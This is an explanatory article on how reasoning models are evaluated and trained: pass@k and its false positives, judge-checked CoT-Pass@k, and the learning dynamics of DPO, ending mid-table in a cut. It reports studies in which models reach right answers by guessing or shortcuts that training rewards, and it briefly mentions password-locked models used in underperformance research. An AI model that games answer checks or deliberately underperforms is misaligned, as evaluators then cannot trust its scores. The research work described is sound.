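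Even the hand labels may be too lenient. In one of the two examples printed under "steps not explained", the problem is to evaluate sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva wrongly treated the sum of the arcsines as arcsin 0.9 and their difference as arcsin 0.1, then multiplied 0.9 by 0.1 to get 0.09. The answer is right only because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) equals sin²x − sin²y, which factorises as (sin x + sin y)(sin x − sin y), or 0.9 · 0.1 in this case.

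Still, more than half of these one-in-256 successes passed the check. On open-ended problems, a rare right answer is often a real solution. The risk of a false positive grows with difficulty. Among Minerva's right answers under greedy decoding, the false-positive rate was below 5% at the easiest level of MATH and 30% at the hardest.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same trend with problem difficulty when annotators checked solutions from Llama and Qwen models. They also compared pass@k with having a reward model pick one of the samples. On AIME problems, pass@k was far ahead under automatic grading, but its lead shrank once the annotators removed false positives. Part of the original gap therefore came from a shortage of sound solutions, rather than from the reward model's failure to pick them.

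Newer models also reach right answers by shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) used a panel of model judges, calibrated against PhD experts, to examine 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's right answers came from guessing, numerical search or similar shortcuts at a step the problem was meant to test. These figures are rough because the panel agreed with the experts on only about 75% of solutions.

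A shortcut isn't always luck, though. In one problem, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so finding these six proves the answer is correct, and the same search would work on similar problems.

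A second experiment gives better evidence that the models lacked the ability. Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of problems answered correctly with a proper derivation fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Without shortcuts, the models mostly declined to answer instead of finding a derivation.

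### Counting only samples with sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, built a check of the reasoning into the metric. Their CoT-Pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning before the answer) uses the standard estimator but replaces c, the number of samples with a right answer, with d, the number that also have correct reasoning:

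1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

In the earlier example with eight samples, two right answers and k = 4, pass@k was 0.786. If only one of the two right answers has sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@k is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It assessed each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules for accepting a solution: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also read some of the rejected solutions. In one, Qwen2.5-32B had to find a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola. It assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the diagonals' intersection away from the origin, contradicting the problem, yet reached the right answer, 480.

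Wen and colleagues were responding to a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and others that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions at large k. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 math problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on pass@k but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500, where the base model could already solve most problems properly. For code, they kept ordinary pass@k because a program that passes its tests is much harder to guess than a number.

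Lucky guesses also earn rewards during training. Suppose 20% of a model's responses use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 80% use unsound reasoning and are right 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, so before scaling, GRPO gives sound responses an average score of +0.64 and unsound ones −0.16. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, and Wen and colleagues prove that this holds whenever sound reasoning is more likely to lead to the right answer. But an individual lucky guess scores +0.74, the same as a properly derived answer, and in this example 31% of the right answers are lucky guesses. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question, the judge found that only about 70% of those right answers were soundly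 reasoned.

### Can a model judge the reasoning?

CoT-Pass@k is only as good as its judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges on 720 solutions with right answers, each in its original form and in four deliberately damaged versions. One judge, R1-distill, was the model that Wen and colleagues had used. The judges accepted:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill |
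|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout the solution | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The second row matters most, because in CoT-Pass@k the judge sees only solutions with the right answer. Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on acceptance, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered it by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly reacted to whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed.

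Other tests found similar leniency. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found that three frontier models gave high completeness scores even to solutions with substantial parts missing. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a case in which a formal checker rejected a step that needed a rule the solution had left out, while the model judges accepted the step, apparently filling in the missing rule themselves.

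These results cast more doubt on a judge's approvals than on its rejections. The judges accepted at least 90% of the original solutions, so they seem to rarely reject sound work. A single changed digit is also a subtler error than treating a rhombus as a square. In a separate comparison by Taşaltı and colleagues, the Qwen3.6 judge approved only 61.6% of the correct answers from the older Qwen2.5 models, so it does catch some kinds of bad reasoning. CoT-Pass@k is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how many problems a model solves soundly.

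For newer models, that limit is only slightly lower than pass@k. The average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for a group of newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The metric cannot show whether the newer models reason better or their mistakes are harder for the judge to spot.

As with faulty code tests, the judge's errors matter more as k grows. If the judge wrongly approves a lucky guess in one of every 1,000 samples, CoT-Pass@k reaches 64% at k = 1,024 even for a model that never reasons soundly.

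### Requiring more than one success

Another approach ignores the reasoning and asks how often the model succeeds. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are right. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average, across success-rate thresholds, of the share of problems a model solves at least that often. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 1,024, about 64% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1%, so pass@k mostly measures whether the model ever solves a problem. On a harder test of five types of OMEGA math problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time.

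To exclude guessing, the threshold must exceed the chance rate. With four options, a uniform guesser has p = 0.25 on every problem and gets a perfect Cover@0.2. The number of samples must also be large enough. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) points out that any threshold up to 1/k is the same as requiring one success in k samples. With 16 samples, a 5% threshold requires one right answer and a 10% threshold requires two. For a guesser choosing among 30 values, requiring the second success lowers the chance of passing from 42% to 10%.

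*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends estimating p, the probability that a single sample is correct, with a Bayesian interval instead of reporting pass@k. With a uniform prior, one correct sample out of 64 gives a 95% interval for p of 0.4% to 8.3%. Random guessing among 30 possible answers would be right 3.3% of the time, which falls within that interval, so the single success is no evidence that the model did better than guessing.

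### How far a rare success is from a reliable one

At very large k, a correct sample is weak evidence that a model has a useful ability, even when the reasoning is sound. With enough attempts, ordinary sampling could produce almost any text, even a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. Training that raises a success rate from one in a million to nearly 100% turns a useless system into a reliable one, even though it could be described as merely making an existing answer more likely.

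The number of times a success rate p must double to reach 100% is log₂(1/p), which measures its distance from certainty in bits. A rate of one in eight is 3 bits away, and one in a million is about 20. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step's success rate to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time, a gain of 18.5 bits. Each step gained less than one bit, so modest improvements in steps the model could already do add up to an ability it practically lacked before.

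The same scale can account for guessing. A blind guess is 2 bits from certainty on a four-option question and about 10 bits from certainty on an AIME problem. A model that solves an AIME problem once in 64 attempts is 6 bits away, which is about 4 bits better than a blind guess. A model that gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time is only 2 bits away but does no better than chance.

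A single worked example was often enough to train the password-locked models, so distance in bits does not measure how hard the training will be. The distance matters much more when a model has to learn from its own samples. With eight attempts per problem, a model that is 3 bits away gets at least one success on 66% of problems, compared with about 0.0008% for a model that is 20 bits away.

### Estimating what a model could be trained to do

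An evaluator can remove much of the guessing before sampling by making multiple-choice questions open-ended. Taşaltı and colleagues did this with 166 exam questions, and native speakers checked that each still had a single answer. If the format has to stay, counting the correct samples is more informative than checking whether there was at least one. On an AIME problem, a blind guesser gets at least one right answer in 64 attempts about 6% of the time, but gets at least three in only about one in 25,000 sets of 64. Models favour some numbers over others, so grading the same samples against the answers to other problems gives a fairer baseline.

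The evaluator should then read some of the solutions that succeeded only once or twice, because false positives are probably most common there. If most are sound and the success rate is a few per cent or more, training on the model's own samples can reinforce sound solutions. If the successes are mostly guesses, the same training may reward guessing, and pass@k will overstate what it can achieve. Other kinds of training could still work when pass@k is low, so an evaluator who needs to know how capable the model could become should also fine-tune it on good worked solutions and test it on new problems.

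## How preference training on a model's own wrong answers works

Preference training raises the probability of one response relative to another. It can use a model's own samples whenever they include both a right and a wrong answer to the same problem.

### Building the pairs

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, describe a simple version of the procedure. Each round has four steps:

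1. Sample N responses to every training problem from the current model.
2. Mark each response by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.
3. Pair right responses with wrong responses to the same problem.
4. Train the model on the pairs, and start the next round with the trained model.

"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" used Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is much larger than most models in this research. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it sampled 30 responses to each of about 7,500 training problems and formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong response. If a problem had too few of either, some responses were reused. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

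A problem yields no pair if all N responses are right or all are wrong. GRPO also gets no signal from these problems. If each response is right with probability p, the chance of at least one pair is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. Eight samples yield a pair 99% of the time at p = 0.5, 34% of the time at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and 8% of the time at p = 0.01. With 30 samples, the 34% rises to 79% and the 8% to 26%.

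As the model improves, it produces fewer wrong answers to learn from. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the number of preference pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to get more wrong responses. For GSM8K problems that the model never solved, they added the human-written solution to the set of right responses, so some of the preferred responses were not the model's own.

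### The DPO loss and its gradient

Let R be the right response in a pair and W the wrong one. Let π(R) be the probability that the model in training gives to R. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, and π_ref(R) is the probability it gives to R. The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(h), with h = β · [log(π(R)/π_ref(R)) − log(π(W)/π_ref(W))]

where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a strength parameter that the researcher chooses. The margin h measures how far training has moved the two responses apart since the start of the round. It begins at zero for every pair, because the model and its reference are then identical.

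The gradient follows in two steps. The derivative of −log σ(h) with respect to h is −σ(−h), and the reference probabilities are constants, so only the π terms contribute:

∇L = −β · σ(−h) · [∇log π(R) − ∇log π(W)]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises R and lowers W. The weight σ(−h) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the pair separates, so training concentrates on the pairs it has separated least.

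The weight falls to 0.1 once the ratio π(R)/π(W) has grown by a factor of 9^(1/β). At β = 0.5 this factor is 81. At β = 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, it is about 3.5 billion. Even this requires only a small change per token, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in R by about 5% and lower that of each token in W by about 5%. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference before the weight becomes small.

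The weight depends only on how much the ratio has changed, not on which response was more likely at the start. Suppose W begins 100,000 times as likely as R. When the two become equally likely, the weight is 0.24 if β = 0.1, so training continues to raise R relative to W. If β = 0.5, the weight at that point is 0.003, so training on this pair nearly stops before R catches up. The loss can also improve while both responses become less likely, as long as W's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call the fall in R's probability likelihood displacement.

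The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. DPO therefore pushes up the probability of every token in R, including any mistakes, and pushes down the probability of every token in W, including the correct steps. The only exception is any opening the two responses share, because the terms for those tokens cancel.

### Fine-tuning on right answers only

A simpler method, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, discards the wrong responses and fine-tunes the model on its own right ones. Its gradient contains only the R term. Right and wrong responses to a problem share much of their wording and style, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of the other. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on right responses alone, the probability of the wrong responses rose too and stayed close to that of the right ones. A model that fitted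 the right responses perfectly would have no probability left for wrong ones, because probabilities sum to one.

Plain DPO was not reliably better, so they added a term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for R:

−α · log π(R) / (number of tokens in R), with α = 1

The results for a single greedy answer per problem were:

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
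|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on right responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the added term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Training ran for four rounds on GSM8K and three on the other two tests. On GSM8K, the probability of the right responses fell during training with plain DPO but rose with the added term. Fine-tuning on the right responses before plain DPO did not help (accuracy was 60.3%), so the term has to be present during the preference training.

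The added term is small at first. For a 200-token response and β = 0.1, DPO initially pushes R up with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for the added term. But the added term does not shrink as the pair separates, and it becomes larger than DPO's coefficient once the DPO weight drops below 0.05.

Training a second round on new samples also helped more than adding pairs to the first. From a baseline of 73.1% on GSM8K, doubling the number of first-round pairs raised accuracy to 74.8%, while a second round with new samples raised it to 78.0%.

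On all three tests, the trained model's single answer was more accurate than a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained model, which scored 70.7%, 82.9% and 18.8%. That vote is roughly the limit for training without labels, so the model probably learned something more from the labels. ARC is the clearest evidence for this, because it has no human-written solutions that could have contributed to the gain.

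### How close DPO comes to reinforcement learning

At the start of a round, DPO and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction on any given problem. If DPO uses one random pair per problem, sampled from the model at temperature 1, its average update is proportional to the average gradient of log π over right responses minus the average over wrong ones. The average GRPO update, before any further scaling, is proportional to the same difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. GRPO therefore gives a problem with p = 0.05 about a fifth of the weight of one with p = 0.5, while DPO gives equal weight to every problem that yields a pair. The methods diverge further after the first updates, because DPO keeps training on pairs from the start of the round while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new samples.

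*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared preference training with reinforcement learning. Six rounds of preference training on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on five mathematics tests from 32.0% to 48.2%. Four versions of the same model that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7% to 48.7%. Neither method used extra worked solutions.

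The average slightly overstates DPO's performance. On MATH500 it scored 74.8%, below all four of the other versions (76.2% to 80.4%). It had the highest score on AMC23, but that set has only 40 competition problems, and its three-problem lead over the next of these models added 1.5 points to its average. DPO's advantage in computing power is clearer. The full process took about a day on four A800 GPUs, compared with a day on eight A100s for one of the reinforcement learning runs and a day and a half on 32 H100s for another.

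The gains also depend heavily on the starting model. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues ran one round of DPO, sampling eight answers per problem and randomly choosing one pair of right and wrong answers from each problem. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.2% to 74.2% on MATH500, with pass@8 almost unchanged, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 21.6% to 20.0%. Llama had solved 48.2% of the MATH500 problems at least once in eight attempts, so a shortage of training pairs is unlikely to fully explain its lack of improvement.

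### Pairs that start at the first wrong step

A wrong response often contains a lot of correct work. In one example from *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the model added 0.04 instead of subtracting it. The rest of the reasoning can be sound despite a slip like this, but DPO on whole responses pushes down the probability of the correct steps along with the error.

Hwang and colleagues instead looked for the step where each wrong response first went wrong. They sampled four completions from the end of every step and marked the first step from which all four failed, which they call the first pit. In their training pairs, the prompt contains the problem and all the steps before the pit. The preferred response is a correct solution continued from there to the end, and the rejected response is the pit step alone. Because the earlier steps are in the prompt, training does not lower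 their probability.

They tested this on three 7-billion-parameter models after first fine-tuning each on its own right answers. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, different ways of building the pairs gave:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole right response | Whole wrong response | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Right solution from before the pit | Pit step only | 78.5% | 37.7% |
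| Right solution from before the pit | Pit step and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Next right step only | Pit step only | 75.7% | 35.8% |

The model scored 34.8% on MATH before any preference training. Training on whole-response pairs barely raised that score, while training on pairs that start at the first wrong step (the "pit") raised it by about three points.

A step marked as a pit can still be correct. If the model reaches the right answer from a step 20% of the time, four completions all fail 41% of the time. When Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 completions per step instead of four from Mistral-7B on MATH, the average position of the pit moved from step 1.9 to step 3.1, so many of the earlier pits were steps from which the model could recover. But using more completions did not improve the trained model, which scored 17.1% instead of 17.5%. Steering a model away from steps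 that usually lead it to fail may help even when those steps are correct.

The source of the correct completions also mattered. With 5,800 training pairs, Mistral-7B reached 68.5% on GSM8K using its own completions and 66.8% using those of DeepSeek-Math, the stronger solver. It reached 69.1% with GPT-4, but GPT-4 located the errors directly instead of sampling completions.

### Why credit for individual steps matters

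*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) explains these results with two quantities from reinforcement learning. A step's value, Q, is the probability that a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer. A step's advantage is its Q minus the Q of the previous step.

Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time from the start, 65% of the time after its first step, and 10% of the time after its second step and again after its third. The advantages of the three steps are +5, −55 and 0 percentage points. Only the second step reduced the model's chance of success, but training on a preference pair that rejects the whole response makes all three steps less likely.

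A correct response can also contain a bad step. In one GSM8K problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 more from her family. The model wrote that she needs 100 · 2 = 200 dollars in total, then computed 100 / 2 = 50 and subtracted 45 to get the right answer, 5. Fine-tuning on this response would teach the model the useless doubling. A step-level method can detect the doubling step because its estimated advantage was low.

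Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a certain kind of step-level pair has the same optimal model as a form of reinforcement learning that weights the log-probability of each step by exp(advantage/β). The two responses in each pair must share the same earlier steps. The rejected next step comes from the model, and the preferred one comes from a distribution that favours steps with high advantages. Their practical method approximates this by cutting each wrong response at its lowest-value step. They estimate each step's value by having the model try five times to finish the response from there.

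"RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight ..." started by fine-tuning DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training on standard DPO pairs did no better than fine-tuning on these solutions. Fine-tuning on the trained model's own correct responses improved results as much as doubling the number of problems, and training on step-level pairs improved them as much as using eight times as many problems.

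The eightfold figure describes data efficiency, and the gain in accuracy is much smaller. In the paper's fitted curves, the error rate under ordinary fine-tuning is proportional to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Step-level credit fails when the value estimates are poor. If a model can recover from a bad step on its training problems, that step gets a high value, and training reinforces it. Memorisation causes a similar failure. In a toy task, Setlur and colleagues asked a small model for the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Only the first move is hard, since the rest can be copied from the input. Step-level training worked well on models that had received little or moderate fine-tuning. It gave no benefit to a heavily fine-tuned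 model, which had memorised the first move for its training graphs. Every step then appeared to have a high value, so the estimates no longer identified the first move as the one the model had failed to learn properly.

### How much of the gain comes from correctness

These methods assume that the model learns from the difference between right and wrong answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption by training Nemotron-8B, an Nvidia reasoning model, on four kinds of preference pairs: a right answer preferred over a wrong one, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four sets used the same 3,500 problems.

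Every version improved on the untrained model's average of about 71.1% on mathematics tests. The version trained to prefer right answers to wrong ones scored highest, at 73.0%, and the version trained to prefer one wrong answer to another scored lowest, at 71.9%. Even the version trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones gained at least 0.8 points. On science and other technical questions, the two versions trained to reject wrong responses scored about 57.2%, and the two trained to reject right responses scored about 56.7%.

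The result of training the model to prefer wrong answers over right ones is the hardest to explain. At the start of training, swapping the labels of a pair exactly reverses its gradient. If the model learned only from the difference between right and wrong answers, the swapped pairs should at first have hurt it about as much as the normal pairs helped.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. A separate experiment gives this some support. They used a strong and a weak model to create 16,500 pairs and had a third model score the reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality differences worked about as well as training on all of them. But reasoning quality does not easily explain the wrong-over-right result, because wrong responses are unlikely to contain better reasoning on average. Part of the gain may come from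 making the rejected responses less likely, whether they are right or wrong. Lee and colleagues also picked the best-performing checkpoint near the end of each run, which would inflate the results for all four versions if they chose it using test scores.

The experiment is also a weak test of training on a model's own mistakes, because a different model, Nemotron-4B, wrote all the responses. Tu and colleagues used a model's own samples and flipped the labels on a growing share of the pairs. A few flips did little harm, but accuracy dropped significantly with more, so the direction of the preference clearly mattered in this experiment. However, they had chosen the pairs partly with a reward model that scores each reasoning step, so flipping a pair reversed the preference for better reasoning as well as for the right answer.

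In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training a model to prefer one wrong answer over another produced about 40% of the gain from training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Correctness is therefore probably part of the signal, but an improvement over the untrained model does not prove it. A better test is to compare training on normal pairs with training on shuffled or reversed pairs made from the same responses.

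### When the model provides its own labels

Without reference answers, a researcher can build preference pairs by treating the model's majority vote as correct. Like other training on the most common answer, this makes the model worse when that answer is wrong. In the earlier example, the right answer is 15, but the model gives 12 in 50% of its samples and 15 in only 20%. Every preferred response then ends in 12. If the rejected responses are drawn at random from the rest, 40% of them end in 15. Those pairs directly lower the probability of 15 relative to 12, and none of the pairs raise it. With correct labels, every preferred response would end in 15, and 62.5% of the rejected ones would end in 12.

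If training continues until every sample gives the wrong answer, 12, the problem yields no more pairs, and the model keeps giving that answer. Most vote-based pairs would favor the correct answer on MATH problems, but not on GPQA Diamond for the models that Bahuguna tested.

The model can also judge each of its own responses. This can correct a wrong majority, but only if the model approves right responses more often than the most common wrong ones. In the example above, suppose it approves 80% of responses ending in 15 and 60% of those ending in 12. Keeping only the approved responses multiplies the ratio of 15 to 12 by 4/3. If each round of training reproduces that change in the model's responses and the approval rates stay the same, 15 becomes more common than 12 after four rounds. If the model approves 12 more often than 15, each round makes the error worse.

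In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how useful a model's judgements of its own answers are. They sampled 128 responses per problem, had the same model judge each one, and compared the accuracy of the approved responses with that of all responses. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5-7B was right 53.2% of the time, and the responses it approved were about 4 percentage points more accurate. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own work. On trivia questions, the gain was below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either.

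Qwen-1.5 models were then fine-tuned on their own approved responses over several rounds. Unlike DPO, this method trains only on positive examples and does not explicitly lower the probability of rejected responses. The advantage of the approved responses shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the early improvement was superficial. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than the approved responses they had learned from, because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

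For Qwen-1.5-7B, pass@k rose at small k but fell at large k. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to problems on which the model converged on a wrong answer it had marked as correct. When they repeated the experiment with labels based on the true answers, pass@k at large k did not fall. It still fell with labels from the much larger Qwen-1.5-72B, because that model also marked some wrong answers as correct.

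## Where the probability taken from a wrong answer goes

Preference training and reinforcement learning make wrong responses less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability a wrong response loses goes to other responses, some of which are also wrong. Which responses gain depends largely on how likely each was before the update.

### One downward step

Suppose a model chooses among a few possible answers and gives each a separate score z, also known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

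π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The log-probability of an answer y is therefore z_y − log Σ_j e^(z_j). Its derivative is 1 − π_y with respect to the answer's own score, and −π_j with respect to the score of any other answer j. Penalising y moves every score against these derivatives. With a step of size η:

- the score of y falls by η(1 − π_y)
- the score of every other answer j rises by η·π_j

Common answers therefore get a larger boost than rare ones.

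The first row below gives a model's probabilities for four answers to a problem, of which only B is right. With η = 1, penalising A lowers its score by 0.50 and raises the scores of B, C and D by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Multiplying each probability by e to the power of its score change gives 0.303, 0.405, 0.174 and 0.053 for A, B, C and D. Dividing these by their sum, 0.935, gives the new probabilities in the second row.

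| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After penalising A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| After penalising C | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| After penalising D | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Penalising A makes the right answer the most common one, but penalising D, which is just as wrong, raises A's probability and slightly lowers B's. D loses less than 0.04 while A gains almost 0.08, so more than half of A's gain comes from B and C.

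Penalising the most common wrong answer does not always make the right answer the most likely. If B and C swap probabilities, so that the right answer, B, starts at 0.15 and the wrong answer C starts at 0.30, penalising A raises B only to 0.19 but raises C to 0.43, making C the most likely answer.

### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland coined the term "squeezing effect" for this movement of probability onto the most likely answer. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren states that penalising an answer always raises the probability of the most likely remaining answer and may lower the probability of the others. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the penalised answer is unlikely.

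A pulls ahead because the gradient, besides lowering D's score, raises the other scores, and raises A's the most. If training only lowered D's score, by the same 0.95, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would make A, B and C each grow by 3%, to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.15.

For a small step, a simple rule shows which answers gain. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent samples agree. When training penalises y, another answer j gains probability only if

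π_j + π_y > S

In the example, S is 0.365. Penalising D raises only answers with probability above 0.315, so A gains, but B, at 0.30, is just below the threshold. Penalising A raises every other answer because A's probability, 0.50, exceeds S. Penalising the most common answer has the same effect in any distribution, since S is never larger than the highest probability.

### Why current wrong answers are safer to penalise

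On-policy samples come from the model's current distribution, so in the example training would penalise A ten times as often as D. Occasional penalties on D still hurt the right answer slightly, but the penalties on A far outweigh them. If the right answer has probability p, the average effect of penalising on-policy wrong answers on its log-probability is

η · p · (1 − 2p + S)

for a small step. This is always positive, because S is at least p². *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a penalty on a wrong token's probability instead of its logarithm. That multiplies every score change by the token's current probability, so a rare token again causes little movement.

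A wrong answer that was common when a researcher collected it can become rare during training. In the earlier case, the right answer starts at 0.15, A at 0.50 and C at 0.30. If training penalises A four times in a row, the right answer goes to 0.19, 0.20, 0.17 and then 0.11. The first two penalties help it, but by the third A is rare, and C absorbs the probability, ending at 0.86. If training penalises whichever wrong answer is currently the most common, the four penalties fall on A, C, A and C, and the right answer ends as the most likely answer, at 0.40.

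DPO is prone to this problem because it keeps training on pairs from the start of a round, and their weight shrinks slowly when β is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce their influence enough.

From the first training step, a model may be unlikely to produce wrong answers that came from another model or from a much older version of itself. Ren offers this as a reason why DPO on fresh samples often beats DPO on a fixed dataset.

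### Long responses and shared parameters

The calculation so far treats each answer as a single token with its own score. Under that assumption, preference training would be safe, because a step that raises one answer and penalises another with equal strength always makes the preferred answer more likely. Suppose one step raises B and penalises D. Raising B lowers the scores of A and C, and penalising D raises them by the same amount, so B's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the others don't change. B's probability goes from 0.30 to 0.55, and A's drops to 0.34.

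The model computes a separate softmax at every token of a response. The two responses in a pair share the same preceding text only up to the first token where they differ, so the cancellation works only there. After that, the alternatives to each penalised token get no matching upward step. A sampled response of several hundred tokens usually includes some that the model considered unlikely. Penalising those can shift probability onto the most likely token at that position, even if the response is on-policy. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) make the same point about GRPO in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, where they say that penalising the most likely token can flatten the distribution, while penalising a lower-ranked one can sharpen it.

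Ren tested whether the upward and downward steps still cancel over a sequence. He trained a small model with a 16-token vocabulary to predict each token from the one before it, using pairs of random sequences that contained nothing to learn. The predictions became flatter with upward steps only and more concentrated with equal upward and downward steps.

Real models also share parameters across all responses and all problems, so a penalty on one response changes the scores of others. Let g_R and g_W be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the right response R and the wrong response W. A small DPO step changes the log-probability of R in proportion to

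‖g_R‖² − g_R · g_W

The first term is the effect of R's own upward step, and the second is the spillover to R from the penalty on W. If the overlap is larger than ‖g_R‖², the right response becomes less likely even though the upward step is meant to make it more likely. Penalties from other pairs add to the spillover.

Ren tracked these changes in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 chat prompts with ready-made preference pairs. After prolonged DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected responses and random text absent from the training data had all become less likely. The probability had moved to sequences made up of the model's most likely token at each position, which do not necessarily form a sensible response.

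In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured these changes for Pythia-410M on chat data. The log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred responses and by 26.35 for rejected responses, while it rose by 5.85 for the most likely tokens. A fall of 11.90 makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but over a 100-token response this is a drop of only about 11% per token.

### Likelihood displacement

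Several groups had noticed likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training. They blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its name and showed that it happens without most of these complications. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, fine-tuned them to give the preferred one-word reply, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of one-token replies. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

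| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
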